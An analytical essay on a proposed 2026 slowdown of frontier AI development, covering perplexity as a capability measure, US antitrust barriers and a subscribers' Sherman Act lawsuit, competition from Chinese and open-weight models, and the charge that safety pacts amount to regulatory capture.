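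Limiting the ability of AI models requires a way to measure it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed perplexity eight days earlier (Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. If it assigns the correct fragment probability *p*, its loss on that fragment is −ln *p*, so a confident correct prediction has a loss close to zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

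OpenAI measures its models' loss on its private code, which it keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1. A limit would therefore need a precise measurement, because a small change in the score can accompany a large change in what a model can do.

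Perplexity is useful for an agreement because a developer can measure it during pre-training, and so stop before having a finished model it is tempted to use.

According to The Rupture Brief, one of two objections Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised on December 4 was that developers test their models on different code, so their scores are not comparable. An outside evaluator could solve this by testing every model on the same secret text.

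The other objection, that perplexity measures only pre-training, is harder to answer. Developers can make a model much more capable afterwards through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. If an agreement capped only perplexity, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path". They could then race without breaking any rule, so faster detection would not help. Kaplan's post also discusses evaluators embedded in companies, who could watch both stages of training.

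### Why competitors may not simply agree

An agreement to slow down can have the same payoffs as a price-fixing cartel. Two sellers both earn more if they keep prices high, but each gains by secretly undercutting the other. If they cooperate to escape this prisoner's dilemma, their customers pay higher prices. US antitrust law therefore prohibits many of the agreements that would solve such dilemmas, and it applies even to developers who want to slow down for safety.

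Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they normally treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause could count as a limit on output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

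Felstead doubts that safety would suffice as a defence even under the rule of reason. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic to developers trying to prevent a catastrophe, but the developers could spend years in litigation before finding out.

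The legal risk depends on how developers organise a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should pause similar models until the danger is under control. The legal risk is low if each developer makes its own decision under public pressure, because they have no agreement, but high if they sign a contract with each other. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall somewhere in between. Felstead points out that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause more likely to hold also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

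Legal risk also makes cheating more attractive. In the earlier example, suppose possible damages cost each firm half a point a quarter until the agreement collapses. Firms would then have to detect cheating within one quarter instead of three.

Developers can still do a good deal of safety work together. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's publicly released models. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) suggests that they may have left out unreleased models because of antitrust concerns. The main legal routes protect joint research better than a joint slowdown:

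| Route | What it offers | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts apply the rule of reason to joint research, and can limit damages to the actual loss | It excludes agreements that restrict output |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Companies can share information about cyber threats | It may not cover other dangers from AI |
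| Business review by the Justice Department | Companies learn how the department views a specific plan | Private plaintiffs can still sue |
| A law requiring developers to slow down | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. This seems right for shared tests and incident reports, but a binding limit on the pace of development is much riskier under antitrust law.

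Government guidance could also help. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into new ones, according to ProMarket.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They say the four companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They want an injunction and damages of three times their loss.

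The plaintiffs in a Sherman Act lawsuit over the AI slowdown pact argue that the companies made their agreement in public, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Amodei wrote that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief said that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's answer as evidence that they went ahead anyway. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

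The case may be hard to win. Courts require evidence of an agreement, and several executives can support the same idea without making one. The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. OpenAI's later disclosure that it paused work on its top models in September could help them, but OpenAI can answer that it made this decision alone. Even a weak case could make companies more cautious about what they discuss.

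### The dispute over an exemption

Senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). Supporters of an exemption can argue that developers need to talk now, before Congress agrees on a law. Felstead proposes an exemption that would let companies restrict output in response to specific dangers, for a limited time and subject to review.

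For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether competing developers need an antitrust exemption to slow down for safety. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that reduced competition. Another said the government should regulate developers in advance, because their incentives had not led them to make AI safe. The Chamber did not say how many experts answered, so the answers show a range of informed opinion rather than survey results.

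The government is also sceptical. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more safety rules while seeking an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration thinks the companies want protection from competitors, according to another Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption they sought as broad, whereas Amodei had written of a narrow waiver. The scope matters because letting companies share test results would do little harm to customers, while letting them agree on release dates could allow them to delay products for profit.

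A law that limits every developer would avoid the need for an exemption and provide penalties, which the companies' voluntary White House accord lacks. But such a law may not pass. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may push for AI legislation, but they could meet resistance from the White House, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have also had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

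### Foreign rivals and open models

A US law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei accepts that this limits how much American companies can slow down, because Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow by more than their lead. If the lead is six months and American developers work at half speed, they lose half a month of it every month. After a year the lead is gone, and the agreement has provided six months of extra time.

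The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depend partly on copying American models. If that dependence slowed their progress by a quarter, the lead would last two years and the agreement would gain a year. Amodei also wants to keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and to stop Chinese companies from training models on American models' answers. If these measures lengthen the lead, they allow a longer slowdown, but they may also make China less willing to cooperate.

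Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a further problem. No agreement can recall the copies of a model once its developer has published it, and an evaluator inside the company cannot see how people modify them. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, according to the site's spring 2026 report (cited in Global Times, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks*, 2026). If American developers held back new models, some customers could switch to Chinese ones.

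Downloads measure popularity rather than ability, so they do not show that Chinese developers could replace the best American models. A limit on training the most capable models could still work if it included the few companies able to build them, whether or not they publish their models. Willison (2026) reports that Amodei has said Anthropic never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

An international agreement could start with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Amodei thinks governments are most likely to agree to that. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. ABC News reports that he compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep enough to deter the other. The comparison is reasonable, but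 inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing.

China and the United States have begun to discuss AI safety. Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help governments tell an accident from an attack, but it would not limit either side's progress.

### The charge of regulatory capture

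After the heads of the leading developers endorsed a slowdown in September, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to protect its own interests (Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

Chinese commentators made a similar charge. Zhang Xiaorong, director of a Beijing technology research institute, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that the leading companies wanted to turn a temporary lead into lasting barriers for others. Zhang also thought a slowdown would give Anthropic a respectable explanation for weaker growth just before it sold shares. China has its own reasons to oppose American limits on its developers, but the newspaper could also point to Anthropic's enormous computing contracts,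 which are hard to reconcile with an immediate slowdown.

The critics have a good economic argument. If audits and evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its annualized revenue from the third quarter of 2026, while a start-up with $200 million in annual revenue would pay 25%. Lawmakers could avoid much of this imbalance by exempting developers that do not train the most capable models.

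Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on its terms. If every developer is held to the same rate of improvement, the leader stays ahead. A ceiling on how capable models can be lets followers catch up while the leader waits. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a similar law might not delay followers. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore strongest against an equal speed limit with expensive paperwork, and weakest against a ceiling that only the leader has reached.

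Critics who distrust the AI companies can still want a slowdown, provided someone else writes the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the companies regulate themselves, especially since Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but still suggests a way to organise safety talks.

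Mowshowitz has a different complaint about Anthropic's strategy of raising the field's safety standards by leading it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he calls even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company also encourages others to race. He worries that the rules will demand too little, regardless of who benefits from them.

Sacks's dare is a poor test of sincerity. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma would gain from a rule that applied to everyone, but it does better by racing until there is one. Similarly, someone standing at a concert can sincerely want everybody to sit down but be unwilling to sit down alone. Anthropic can therefore consistently support a binding limit while racing in its absence.

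But a company that cares only about profit might behave the same way, because joint restraint could raise its profits too. Two more informative tests are whether a company accepts costs that its rivals do not share and whether it supports rules that it could not control. Anthropic's 14-day wait and OpenAI's September pause meet part of Sacks's challenge, though both were short.

Amodei wants legislation that leaves states free to pass stricter laws in most areas and does not let developers escape liability by complying with federal rules. A company interested only in protecting itself would probably ask for the opposite. But he also supports chip restrictions that hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which could make a slowdown both safer for the United States and more profitable for Anthropic.
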